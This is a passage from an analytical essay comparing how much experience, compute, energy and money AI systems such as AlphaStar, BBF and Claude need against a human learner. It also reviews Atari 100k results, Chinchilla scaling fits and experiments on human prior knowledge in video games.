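The equality no longer holds if the copies train separately for a long time, because each then calculates its changes from different weights. OpenAI had a related problem with old data. The machines playing the games used a recent copy of the weights, and learning slowed significantly if that copy was about eight versions, or a few minutes, behind the one in training. In OpenAI's final system, these machines fetched new weights about once a minute, and AlphaStar's did so every ten seconds.

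Hinton's argument also requires the copies to be the same network. AlphaStar's 12 agents had the same design but different weights and goals, and they never averaged their weights. They influenced one another only by playing, much as human rivals do. The argument therefore applies to the 16,000 matches inside each setup but not to the system as a whole. It applies even less to ordinary use of a language model, where whatever one copy learns in context stays with that copy unless the developers later train on it.

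Even when all the conditions hold, doubling the number of copies doesn't usually halve the elapsed time. Berner and colleagues tested this in the early part of training. When each update used eight times as much play, the network needed about 2.5 times fewer updates to reach a given level of skill. It therefore learned about 2.5 times faster by the clock but used about 3.2 times as much experience (8 ÷ 2.5). They hadn't adjusted the other training settings for each amount of play, and they suspected that the benefit would be larger later in training, when further improvement is harder. Still, we can't treat experience in the identity as a constant, because adding copies reduces elapsed time but often makes sample efficiency worse.

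Hinton concludes that pooling is why chatbots "can learn thousands of times more than any one person". That seems right about how much they know, but people could still be far more sample-efficient, learning more from each page.

### When feedback can't be sped up

A physical robot can't run faster than real time, so developers can gather experience faster only by adding more robots. To get AlphaStar's total experience in 44 days, they would need about 110,000 robots working around the clock. With 100 robots, it would take 133 years. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment", and called reducing it the next challenge.

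It suggested getting around the problem by training in simulation. OpenAI had used the same training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. All the training happened in a simulator, and the finished network then controlled a real hand. This works if someone can build a simulator accurate enough for the task, which is easier for a block than for, for example, a hospital ward.

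When a task requires each attempt to build on the result of the last, extra copies can't reduce the elapsed time below the number of rounds multiplied by the wait for feedback. A plant breeder who gets one harvest a year can plant more fields, but twenty successive generations still take twenty years.

Dota nearly had this problem. A game can take up to two hours to finish on OpenAI's machines, and at first the system collected whole games before learning from them. By then the data could be several hours old, and the changes calculated from it were often useless or harmful. OpenAI fixed this by sending data from unfinished games about once a minute. It could do this because the program was also learning to estimate who was winning, and because its reward included events during the game, such as collecting resources. The same fix would not work for a task that gives no sign of success until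 the end.

### Frames, steps and the Atari 100k test

Experience is hard to compare across studies partly because researchers count it in different units. A program playing a video game often chooses an action only once every few frames. Atari researchers usually apply each chosen action for four frames in a row, a practice called action repeat, so one step for the program equals four frames of the game.

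| Game | Seconds of play per step | Steps in an hour of play | Play in one million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari (4 frames at 60 a second) | 0.067 | 54,000 | 19 hours |
| Dota 2 (4 frames at 30 a second) | 0.133 | 27,000 | 37 hours |
| StarCraft II (AlphaStar's average) | 0.369 | 9,800 | 103 hours |

A million steps can mean less than a day of play or more than four days. Hours of play are the safest unit for comparing AI systems with people because they mean the same thing for both.

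The Atari 100k test is meant to compare programs and people on similar terms by allowing a program very little practice at each of 26 Atari games. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, give the limit as 100,000 steps, while *Optimistic World Models* (2026) gives it as 400,000 frames. These are the same amount, since each step lasts four frames, and *NASDAQ* (2026) lists both. At 60 frames a second, the limit comes to an hour and 51 minutes, which researchers round to two hours. They compare the programs' scores with the usual human baseline, which a professional games tester set after a short period of practice.

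Several programs have beaten the tester on average, and EfficientZero V2 did so by a wide margin in 2024. It plans with its learned model of the game and also re-examines its old recordings with its latest network to learn more from them. Its mean score over the 26 games was 2.43 and its median was 1.29, on a scale where the tester scores 1. Its developers reported "super-human performance within just 2 hours of real-time gameplay".

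The scores vary much more from game to game than that suggests. It beat the tester in 15 of the 26. In Asterix, a game of fast reactions with frequent rewards, it scored about 62,000 to the tester's 8,500. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a detective has to search a city for clues, it scored 100 to the tester's 70,000 or so. A few enormous wins pull the mean far above the median. The LessWrong essay counts nine games in which the tester still beat every deep learning program in the comparison. Most of them require exploration or a long wait for a reward. Already knowing what a clue or a maze is helps people a lot in such games.

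EfficientZero V2's mean still appears to be the highest anyone has reported on the test. *NASDAQ* reports a mean of 0.93 and a median of 0.34 for its own program, and 1.25 and 0.49 for DreamerV3, a well-known program from 2023. DreamerV3 therefore beats the tester on average but gets less than half the tester's score in a typical game. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes one model that learned all 26 games and reached 110% of the tester's score. That model had 52 hours of experience in total, two for each game, so its result isn't quite the same as learning a single game in two hours, although a person would normally have played other games too.

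Feigenbaum and colleagues published the most recent of these results in November 2026. They took an existing program called BBF (for "Bigger, Better, Faster"), trained five copies of its network on the same play, and averaged the copies' estimates of how good each action was. This raised the interquartile mean score from 0.84 to 0.96. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few games with very high scores can't dominate it. These figures can't be compared with EfficientZero V2's 2.43, which is an ordinary mean.

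They also tried a single network about as large as the five combined. It scored 0.72, worse than the original BBF, which has a fifth as many weights. The researchers suspect that it overfitted, learning details of its small sample of play that didn't apply to new play. The scaling formula for language models suggests that larger networks may generally need less data, but with two hours of Atari play, the larger network did worse until the researchers split it into five.

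The human tester needed less elapsed time than the programs. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports how long it took to retrain two of these programs on one consumer graphics card. DreamerV3 needed 4 to 4.5 hours per game and DIAMOND needed 145 to 150, while the tester practised for two hours. The programs are slow because they do a great deal of computation between steps of real play, though more hardware would shorten their times.

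### Does replayed or imagined play count?

Much of that extra work is reusing old experience. Programs such as BBF store their past play and repeatedly sample it to update their weights. The replay ratio is the number of updates per new step of play. DQN, the original Atari program, made one update every four steps, for a ratio of 0.25. BBF does best at a ratio of 8. Over 100,000 steps, DQN would make 25,000 updates and BBF 800,000, but both would be counted as having two hours of experience.

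Replay doesn't help every method. In Dota, Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the program from becoming competent. OpenAI's training method relies on data from the current version of the network, whereas the DQN family can learn from older play. OpenAI Five used each piece of data about once, so its 45,000 years of play contain very little repetition.

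Other programs go further by training a world model of the game and letting the network practise inside it. DreamerV3 does this while it continues to play the real game. Dreamer 4, published in 2025, trained without playing the real game. It learned a simulator of Minecraft, a game of building and exploration, from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and all its trial and error took place inside that simulator. It was the first program to learn purely from recordings how to obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps. According to the LessWrong essay, it also far outperformed earlier programs that had learned from 100 times as much data.

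Dreamer 4 had no hours of its own in the real game, 2,500 hours of watching other people, and a large amount of imagined practice. Any of these could be reported as the amount of experience it needed, and the resulting claims about its sample efficiency would be very different.

Byrnes objects to leaving imagined experience out of the count. Byrnes says that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess and Go, played 40 million training games. If later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting. But Byrnes would still want to know about the 40 million games, because they are a large part of how the program came to play well.

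Byrnes's second reason is that people mostly aren't paying attention to the world while they replay a memory or work through a chess position in their head. Replay therefore takes the place of new experience for people, whereas a program's replay comes in addition to it. Byrnes accepts that replay and imagination are useful if the problem is a shortage of data, but considers them "somewhat off-topic" for comparing current AI systems with humans.

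The essay takes the opposite view, that the brain probably also learns in a world model, and cites evidence that the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, replays past events. A commenter asked Byrnes whether people might run mental simulations that are mostly unconscious and much faster than real life. Byrnes replied that this wasn't plausible and linked to a longer explanation. If people do run such simulations, a person's two hours of Atari also include a lot of uncounted practice, and it would be unfair to count practice of this kind only for the program. Nobody can currently measure how much of it a brain does, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

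I don't think we have to settle whether imagined practice counts as experience to make a useful comparison. A company training a robot cares about the number of real interactions, because they wear out the machine, and imagined practice reduces that number. Someone asking whether a program learns as much from an event as a person does needs to know how many times the program went over that event. Imagined play also can't supply facts about the game that the world model never learned. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that errors in the model limit its usefulness, so an imagined hour shouldn't count as equal to a real one.

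The most useful report would therefore count real interactions, imagined interactions and weight updates separately. Real interactions are steps in the actual game, even though a video game is a simulation. The report should also list any recorded human play, which is experience but not the program's own. The first three columns of the table below give this information for the programs discussed here.

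| Program | Own play in the real game | Recorded human play | Imagined play | Use of its own real steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | about 13,300 years | 18.5 years | none | each step used twice |
| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years | none | none | each step used about once |
| BBF, at its best setting | 2 hours per game | none | none | 8 updates per step |
| Dreamer 4 | none | 2,500 hours | all of its practice | none to use |

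The last column gives data reuse instead of the total number of updates because most of these projects published only the former. Data reuse is a reasonable substitute if the other figures are available, but a total is better, since updates and imagined steps both use compute. For the human tester, we can fill in only the first column, with about two hours per game.

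## Counting compute, energy and money

Replay and imagined practice reduce the hours of play a program needs, but they require more computation per hour. A comparison of hours alone leaves out this extra computation. We can work out an AI system's compute from the size of its network and the amount of training, but for a person we have to estimate how much computing a brain does, and plausible estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

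### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and looked for the number of FLOP per second that would be enough to perform any task a brain can. The report considers four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the FLOP needed to model the brain's parts. A simple version takes 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Multiplying the low values gives 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, and multiplying the high values gives 10<sup>17</sup>.
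- The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scales that system's compute up to the whole brain.
- The limit method uses physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, a limit known as Landauer's principle. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more FLOP than that.
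- The communication method works from how much information brain cells can send one another. Carlsmith mentions it mainly to encourage further work.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method and finds its range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second plausible. He concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> below 10%.

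These figures estimate how many operations would be enough for a computer with the right software to match a brain, not how many operations a brain performs. That software may be very hard to write, and a cleverer program might need far fewer operations.

FLOP counts also leave out memory. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, which matches Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. But it has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 1,250 H100s.

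### Thirty years of thinking and one training run

Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so the central figure for a person's compute by the age of 30 is

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the brain estimates to forecast when training human-level AI would become affordable. One of Cotra's benchmarks, the "lifetime anchor", assumes that training would take roughly as much compute as a person's brain uses while they grow up.

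AI companies rarely publish the equivalent number for their own models, but Anthropic recently gave a rough one for its Claude language models. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and quotes Anthropic as saying that many models "used considerably less", so the table also shows a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

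| FLOP per second to match a brain | FLOP in 30 years | A 10<sup>26</sup> run, in human lifetimes | A 10<sup>25</sup> run, in human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 100 | 10 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

On the central estimate, one of these Claude models used at most 100 times as much compute as a 30-year-old. Across the plausible estimates for the brain, that maximum ranges from 10,000 times as much to the same amount. On the unlikely estimate in the last row, the model used far less compute than the person. Anthropic's word "most" also allows for exceptions, and in a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggests that the company's largest models may have used more. He uses a figure of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for one of them,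 which would triple the ratios in the third column.

The two totals don't cover quite the same things. The brain total includes everything the person did in thirty years, even sleeping and walking, while the training total leaves out later use of the model and the company's earlier experiments. The two learners also haven't reached the same threshold. The model knows far more facts than the 30-year-old but can't do some things the 30-year-old finds easy.

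The gap in compute looks much smaller than the gap in experience. Dwarkesh estimates that a leading model trains on close to a million times as many words as a person hears and reads while growing up, whereas the central ratio for compute is at most a hundred. The ratios differ because a brain does much more computation per word. At Dwarkesh's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second does about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP for each word. A 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run that covers 10 to 100 trillion tokens does 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP for each token, which is 200 to 2,000 times less. However, much of the brain's computation goes to seeing and moving, and all the uncertainty about brain compute applies to this comparison.

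### Energy

Comparing energy is more reliable than comparing compute because we don't need to know how many FLOP a brain's activity is equivalent to. A 20-watt brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in 30 years, roughly what an electric car uses to drive 30,000 kilometres.

If each H100 achieves 40% of its peak speed and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and 97 gigawatt-hours. The run uses about 18,000 times as much energy as the brain. Newer chips do more computation per joule and many Claude models needed less compute, so the real ratio for a typical model is probably lower.

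The energy ratio also depends on whether we count the person's whole body or only the brain. A whole body uses about 100 watts, and a brain can't learn without one. Counting the body reduces the ratio to about 3,700. This seems fairer to me if the machine's total includes cooling, since the body and the cooling system both keep the part that learns in working order.

On the central estimate, the machine needs about 100 times the compute but 18,000 times the energy, because the brain performs roughly 175 times as many FLOP per joule. That advantage almost disappears if the brain is equivalent to 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, and grows to about 17,000 times if it is equivalent to 10<sup>17</sup>.

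Energy matters less to a company than these ratios suggest. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run enough H100s for 10<sup>15</sup> useful FLOP per second costs about 35 cents an hour. Even a machine that drew 10,000 times as much power as a brain would use about $20 of electricity an hour, which is within the range of ordinary hourly wages.

### Money, and sharing it among copies

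Electricity for the whole 10<sup>26</sup> run would cost about $10 million. Renting the chips at $2 to $4 an hour would cost $140 million to $280 million, so most of the money pays for hardware. If raising one person and educating them through university costs $500,000, a round figure for a rich country, the training run costs as much as raising and educating 280 to 560 people.

Chips are only part of what a laboratory spends. Dwarkesh points out that companies selling training data written by human experts earn billions of dollars a year. For each new skill, hundreds of experts write example solutions and marking schemes. The model then tries each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. A full account of the cost would include the experts' fees, the engineers' salaries and the failed runs, just as the cost of a person's education includes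 teachers' salaries.

However we do the accounts, the company pays for training once and then copies the result. Spreading a fixed cost over many uses in this way is called amortisation:

$$\text{cost per copy} = \frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{number of copies}} + \text{cost of running one copy}$$

A person can't be copied, so a hospital that needs a second surgeon has to wait for somebody else to go through medical school. A model can be, so we can divide what went into training it by the number of copies. On the central estimates above, each copy's share would fall to a person's total at 100 copies if we count compute, 280 to 560 if we count money, about 18,000 if we count brain energy and close to a million if we count experience. A popular model handles billions of sessions, far more than any of these numbers.

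Dwarkesh illustrates this with a programmer who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, before becoming competent. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who would be old before starting work and could then work on only one project at a time. Training a model that learns just as slowly may still be worth the money, because the model can work on many projects at once.

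Amortisation lowers the price of a skill without improving learning speed, and it works only for skills that many users need. A new employee may have to learn how one particular company handles its awkward customers. If nobody has written this down, a million sessions at other companies won't help. Each copy of an AI system has to learn from whatever its company can show it, so its sample efficiency matters again.

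### How much data a bigger network can save

Text has been cheap, so companies have had little reason to economise on data, but that is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining quadruples each year. This makes it useful to know how much data a laboratory could save if it had unlimited compute.

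The simplest thing to spend the compute on is a larger network. The Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), gives the formula we met in the case of cars:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As before, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so the second term is the size term and the third is the data term. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP, so a laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose between more weights and more tokens.

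Suppose it has found the best split. Making the network 1% larger reduces the size term by about $\alpha$%. To stay within budget the laboratory has to drop 1% of the tokens, which raises the data term by about $\beta$%. If one change outweighed the other, the laboratory could still improve the split, so at the optimum they must cancel out:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

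The size term is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. If the network becomes infinitely large, the size term vanishes, and the laboratory can reach the same error with $(1+\beta/\alpha)^{1/\beta}$ times less data, as we saw with cars. That saving depends only on the two exponents, so it is the same for any budget. But the original exponents came from a poor fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly, because the fitting software had stopped too early and rounding had made the result worse. Two other papers provide a further check. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from a different collection of text, setting the two exponents equal, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted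 the Chinchilla data again by another method.

| Fit | α | β | Data saved by an infinite network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2 times |

Dwarkesh was right that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, because a factor of six to nine is small compared with a human advantage of a factor of thousands or more.

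### Synapses and parameters

The brain is finite, so its size should explain even less. Dwarkesh estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and a leading model has about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. With Besiroglu's constants, a compute-optimal model made 20 times larger would reach the same error with 4.1 times less data.

Nobody knows whether one synapse is worth one parameter. A synapse's strength may hold several bits of information, and its response to a signal depends on what happened just before. But a language model applies the same weights to every word in a passage, while the brain may need separate synapses to do the same job in different places. If a synapse is worth ten parameters, the saving rises to 5.7 times, and if it is worth a tenth of one, the saving falls to 1.7 times. According to the formula, the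 brain's size can't explain much of the gap under any of these assumptions.

### Was it the right formula?

The formula describes one way of training, in which a network sees mostly fresh text and the settings suit a network of ordinary size for its data. An infinitely large network trained on limited text is a very different case. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the Chinchilla paper's advice on how to split a compute budget is sound. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions of error get worse the further one extrapolates to more compute.

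The Chinchilla data already contained a hint of trouble. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because their errors were unusually high, up to 70% above those of models trained with similar compute. These runs had the least text for their size, under 0.4 tokens per weight when the usual recommendation is about 20, which makes them the closest examples in the data to a huge network trained on little text.

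Kim and colleagues tested this case by limiting their networks to 200 million tokens. With ordinary training, a network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million because it had begun to memorise its text. So the formula underestimates the error from ordinary training, which in practice eventually rises as the network grows.

The researchers then applied much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero and discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. The error now fell steadily as the networks grew, and much faster than Chinchilla predicts, with an exponent of 1.02 instead of 0.34. The 1.4-billion-weight network did as well as ordinary training would with 2.1 times as much text.

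Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better still. Five networks of 1.4 billion weights together matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues estimate that infinitely many infinitely large networks would match ordinary training on 5.17 times as much. They also trained a single network of 300 million weights to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage, so the final product needn't take much compute to run.

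This result counts both for and against Dwarkesh's argument. The effect of size depends on how a model is trained, so the Chinchilla exponent isn't a law of nature. But when Kim and colleagues varied the amount of text from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, all their methods improved with more data at about the same rate. Better training reduced the data needed by a roughly constant factor at every scale. Closing a gap of thousands of times would require either a much larger factor or a method that improves faster as data increases.

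### Getting more from the same text

Training on the same text more than once reduces the amount of text a model needs. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), the main finding of *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* is that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit falls off quickly. Repetition can therefore cut the text needed by a factor of almost four, with little extra compute.

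Another method has the model write new training text from existing text. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues described in 2025, software first finds pairs of related documents in the training collection. A model learns to produce one document of each pair from the other, then writes new documents to add to the collection. In tests with networks of 3 and 6 billion weights, this achieved up to about 60% of the question-answering improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. This is a large benefit from text the laboratory already had, though it isn't equivalent to having 12 times as much real text, because the first extra text usually helps more than the last.

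The highest figure for pretraining from scratch comes from Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*. They trained a network of 1.8 billion weights on only 100 million tokens, making hundreds of passes over them. Every two passes they saved a copy, then raised the learning rate sharply to push the network towards a different solution. After a warm-up, each new copy was trained partly to imitate the one before. They then combined the copies' predictions, giving more weight to copies that worked well together on text not used to train them. After 256 passes, the combination did as well as a standard baseline would with about 12 times as much text, and after 960 passes, with 12.9 times as much.

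Those last 704 passes added very little. The whole run took roughly 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>13</sup> for each distinct token. On the central estimate, a brain uses nearly 200 times as much computation for each word, so this experiment doesn't show what a learner could do with that much. It does suggest that more passes of the same kind would add little.

Kim and colleagues report an even larger figure, 17.5 times, but for a narrower task. They gave extra maths training to an already pretrained model. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, while one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Part of the gain came from better settings, since the original ones were far from ideal for the smaller collection. The model also started with a great deal of prior knowledge, so this is closer to teaching an educated adult than to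 raising a child.

Multiplying the 12.9 from q0 by the full 8.5 from the original scaling law gives only about 110, even though this almost certainly counts some of the same gain twice. Dwarkesh's claim that size alone can't close the gap therefore holds up well, and known training methods don't seem to close it either.

These savings are still hard to compare with the human figure. They all compare models at equal prediction error or equal test scores, but people never reach a language model's prediction error. In the next-token guessing game described earlier, people did worse than a model with 125 million weights. When Dwarkesh says that humans learn from far less data, he means a broader skill, such as the ability to reason or do a job.

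Prediction error can stay the same while that broader skill improves. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical error after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which the scaling formula leaves out. A method that cut the data needed to learn reasoning a thousandfold might therefore barely change the error on web text, and researchers who measure only that error could miss it.

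## Accounting for what each learner already knew

In Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983, the player jumps between drifting ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo and must get inside before time runs out. DQN, DeepMind's original Atari program, played it for 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as a professional tester had practised, and still scored less than 10% of what the tester did. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compares this with an informal trial in which two of the researchers watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, then matched or beat the tester's average within 15 to 20 minutes of practice.

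Later versions of DQN eventually scored much higher, but they learned slowly. One version scored under 3.5% of the tester's score after two hours, 19% after 116 hours, 46% after 231 hours and finally 83%. Random play scores about 1.5%.

A reviewer of the paper objected that DQN and the people were solving different tasks. The people had spent years on related problems, while DQN started with random weights and had to learn to see as well as to play. Lake and colleagues agreed, replying that people "never start completely from scratch" and that a machine meant to learn like a person should face new tasks with a similar background.

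So the Frostbite gap reflects both how well each learner learns and how much each had left to learn. One way to measure prior knowledge is by how much practice it replaces. If a player needs five more minutes of practice without some piece of knowledge, that knowledge saved the player five minutes. Researchers have tried to estimate such savings by preventing people from using what they know, by teaching people something before they play, and by building human knowledge into a program. Others have avoided the problem by raising animals and training neural networks on the same visual input.

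### Hiding what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues designed a game for *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They gave players no instructions, and the only reward came at the end. They then changed how things looked but kept the layout, rules and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

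| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects became plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading looks, such as coins for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looked usable, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
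| Objects became plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects were hidden at once | about 20 | about 40 |

In the last version, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The 20-minute figure may be too low, because so many people gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay.

Even these players could still use a lot of prior knowledge, such as that things fall downwards and that the left arrow moves the character left. In separate versions, rotating the screen by 90 degrees, so that gravity pulled sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to only about three minutes. Nobody ran the full study with everything changed at once, but the researchers built a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They found it extremely hard, even though they had played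 an earlier version hundreds of times.

Dubey and colleagues rank the idea that distinct objects are worth investigating as the most important kind of knowledge, followed by the idea that things that look alike behave alike. They note that infants also acquire these two earliest. I think the ranking is weaker than it looks, because some versions of the game hid two things at once. The decoy version also had plain blocks, so the decoys added 3.4 minutes to the 4.3 that plain blocks alone took. By the same subtraction, making every platform and ladder look different added 2.9 minutes, hiding which surfaces were usable added 2.9, and hiding what the objects were added 2.5, so all four effects are about the same size.

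The four figures add up to 11.7 minutes, but hiding everything added about 18 minutes. The clues partly substitute for one another, so a player who loses one can use the rest. Estimates made by removing one kind of knowledge at a time therefore tend to be too low.

The experiment compared people with programs on a smaller game, because the reinforcement learning programs of the time couldn't solve the full one. People finished the small game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. When the researchers replaced its pictures with meaningless textures, people took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A program with a built-in reward for curiosity took about 4 million inputs with either version. It therefore needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people with the original pictures, and about 600 times as many with the textures. If hiding everything slowed people by a factor of 11, as it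 did in the larger game, the program would still need over 100 times as many inputs as people. Nobody has tested that, and the program's average includes only the runs that succeeded.

The program had some prior knowledge. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, although hiding the other clues made no significant difference. Its convolutional network applied the same detectors to every part of the screen, so an assumption about visual similarity was part of its design.

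Hiding knowledge can also put people at an unfair disadvantage. Random textures make the screen harder to see, as well as hiding knowledge. People also can't switch off their expectations, and wrong ones may be worse than none. Players took 6.1 minutes with misleading objects, compared with 4.3 with plain blocks. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. An adult in a scrambled game is therefore a poor substitute for a learner with no prior knowledge.

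### Teaching people something first

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) changed what people knew before they started playing Frostbite. They recruited people who had never played it and compared average scores in the first game, which ended when the player ran out of lives.

| Condition | Players | Average score in the first game |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 71 | 356 |
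| Birds, fish, crabs and clams blurred | 63 | 417 |
| Watched a good player for 86 seconds | 72 | 1,144 |
| Read the original instruction manual | 72 | 1,848 |

Blurring the animals in Frostbite made no significant difference. Watching someone else play or reading the manual raised scores by roughly 1,000 points, which players otherwise took about five minutes to gain. Tsividis and colleagues conclude that knowing what a bird or a fish is doesn't help a beginner much. A real bird could be food or a threat, but it couldn't knock a person off an ice floe, as the birds in the game do. The researchers think people use more general assumptions about objects to work out quickly how the game operates.

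The Frostbite result may differ from Dubey's because the blur left the water, the ice floes and the igloo recognisable, and these suggest the goal. In Dubey's game, turning the objects into plain blocks hid the key and the door, and more than doubled the time players took. Nearly everyone fetched the key first in the original version, but only 42 of 120 did so when it was a plain block. Knowing what things are seems to help most when it shows the player what to aim for. The Frostbite averages are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the normal game runs from 167 to 545 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

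The same study followed 127 people through 15 minutes of play on four Atari games. They beat random play within a minute, and in three of the games they reached the professional tester's level within the 15 minutes. Within a few minutes, they passed the scores that an improved DQN had reached after 46 and 115 hours. The researchers call that comparison unfair because people start with a working visual system, so they also compared how fast people and programs were improving when their scores were equal. This removes the head start in points, but a person with the same score as a program may still have far more knowledge that will help them improve further.

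### Building human knowledge into the machine

*Human Learning in Atari* varied only what people knew. Some of the same researchers later gave a set of human assumptions to a program, EMPA, described in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021). EMPA assumes from the start that a game consists of objects, which move in a few typical ways and may chase or avoid others. It also assumes that when two kinds of object touch, the same thing happens every time, such as a push, a pickup or a destruction.

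EMPA doesn't know which of these things are true of a particular game. It scores possible descriptions of the game with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{description} \mid \text{play so far}) \propto p(\text{play so far} \mid \text{description}) \times p(\text{description})$$

The last factor is the same for every description, so EMPA initially treats them all as equally likely. Its prior knowledge is in the limits on which descriptions it can consider. A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible descriptions, but picking out one takes only about 125 bits of information. If each observation ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 125 observations would be enough.

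EMPA also seeks informative observations by planning ways to bring together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch each other. It plans moves by using the most probable description as a simulator and searching for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, or at least gets closer to one.

The researchers tested it on 90 simple video games against 300 people, with 20 people on each game. Everyone saw objects as plain coloured squares, with colours assigned at random, so this study hid the meanings of objects as well. The measure of learning efficiency was

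$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

A learner that completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. One that completes two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less.

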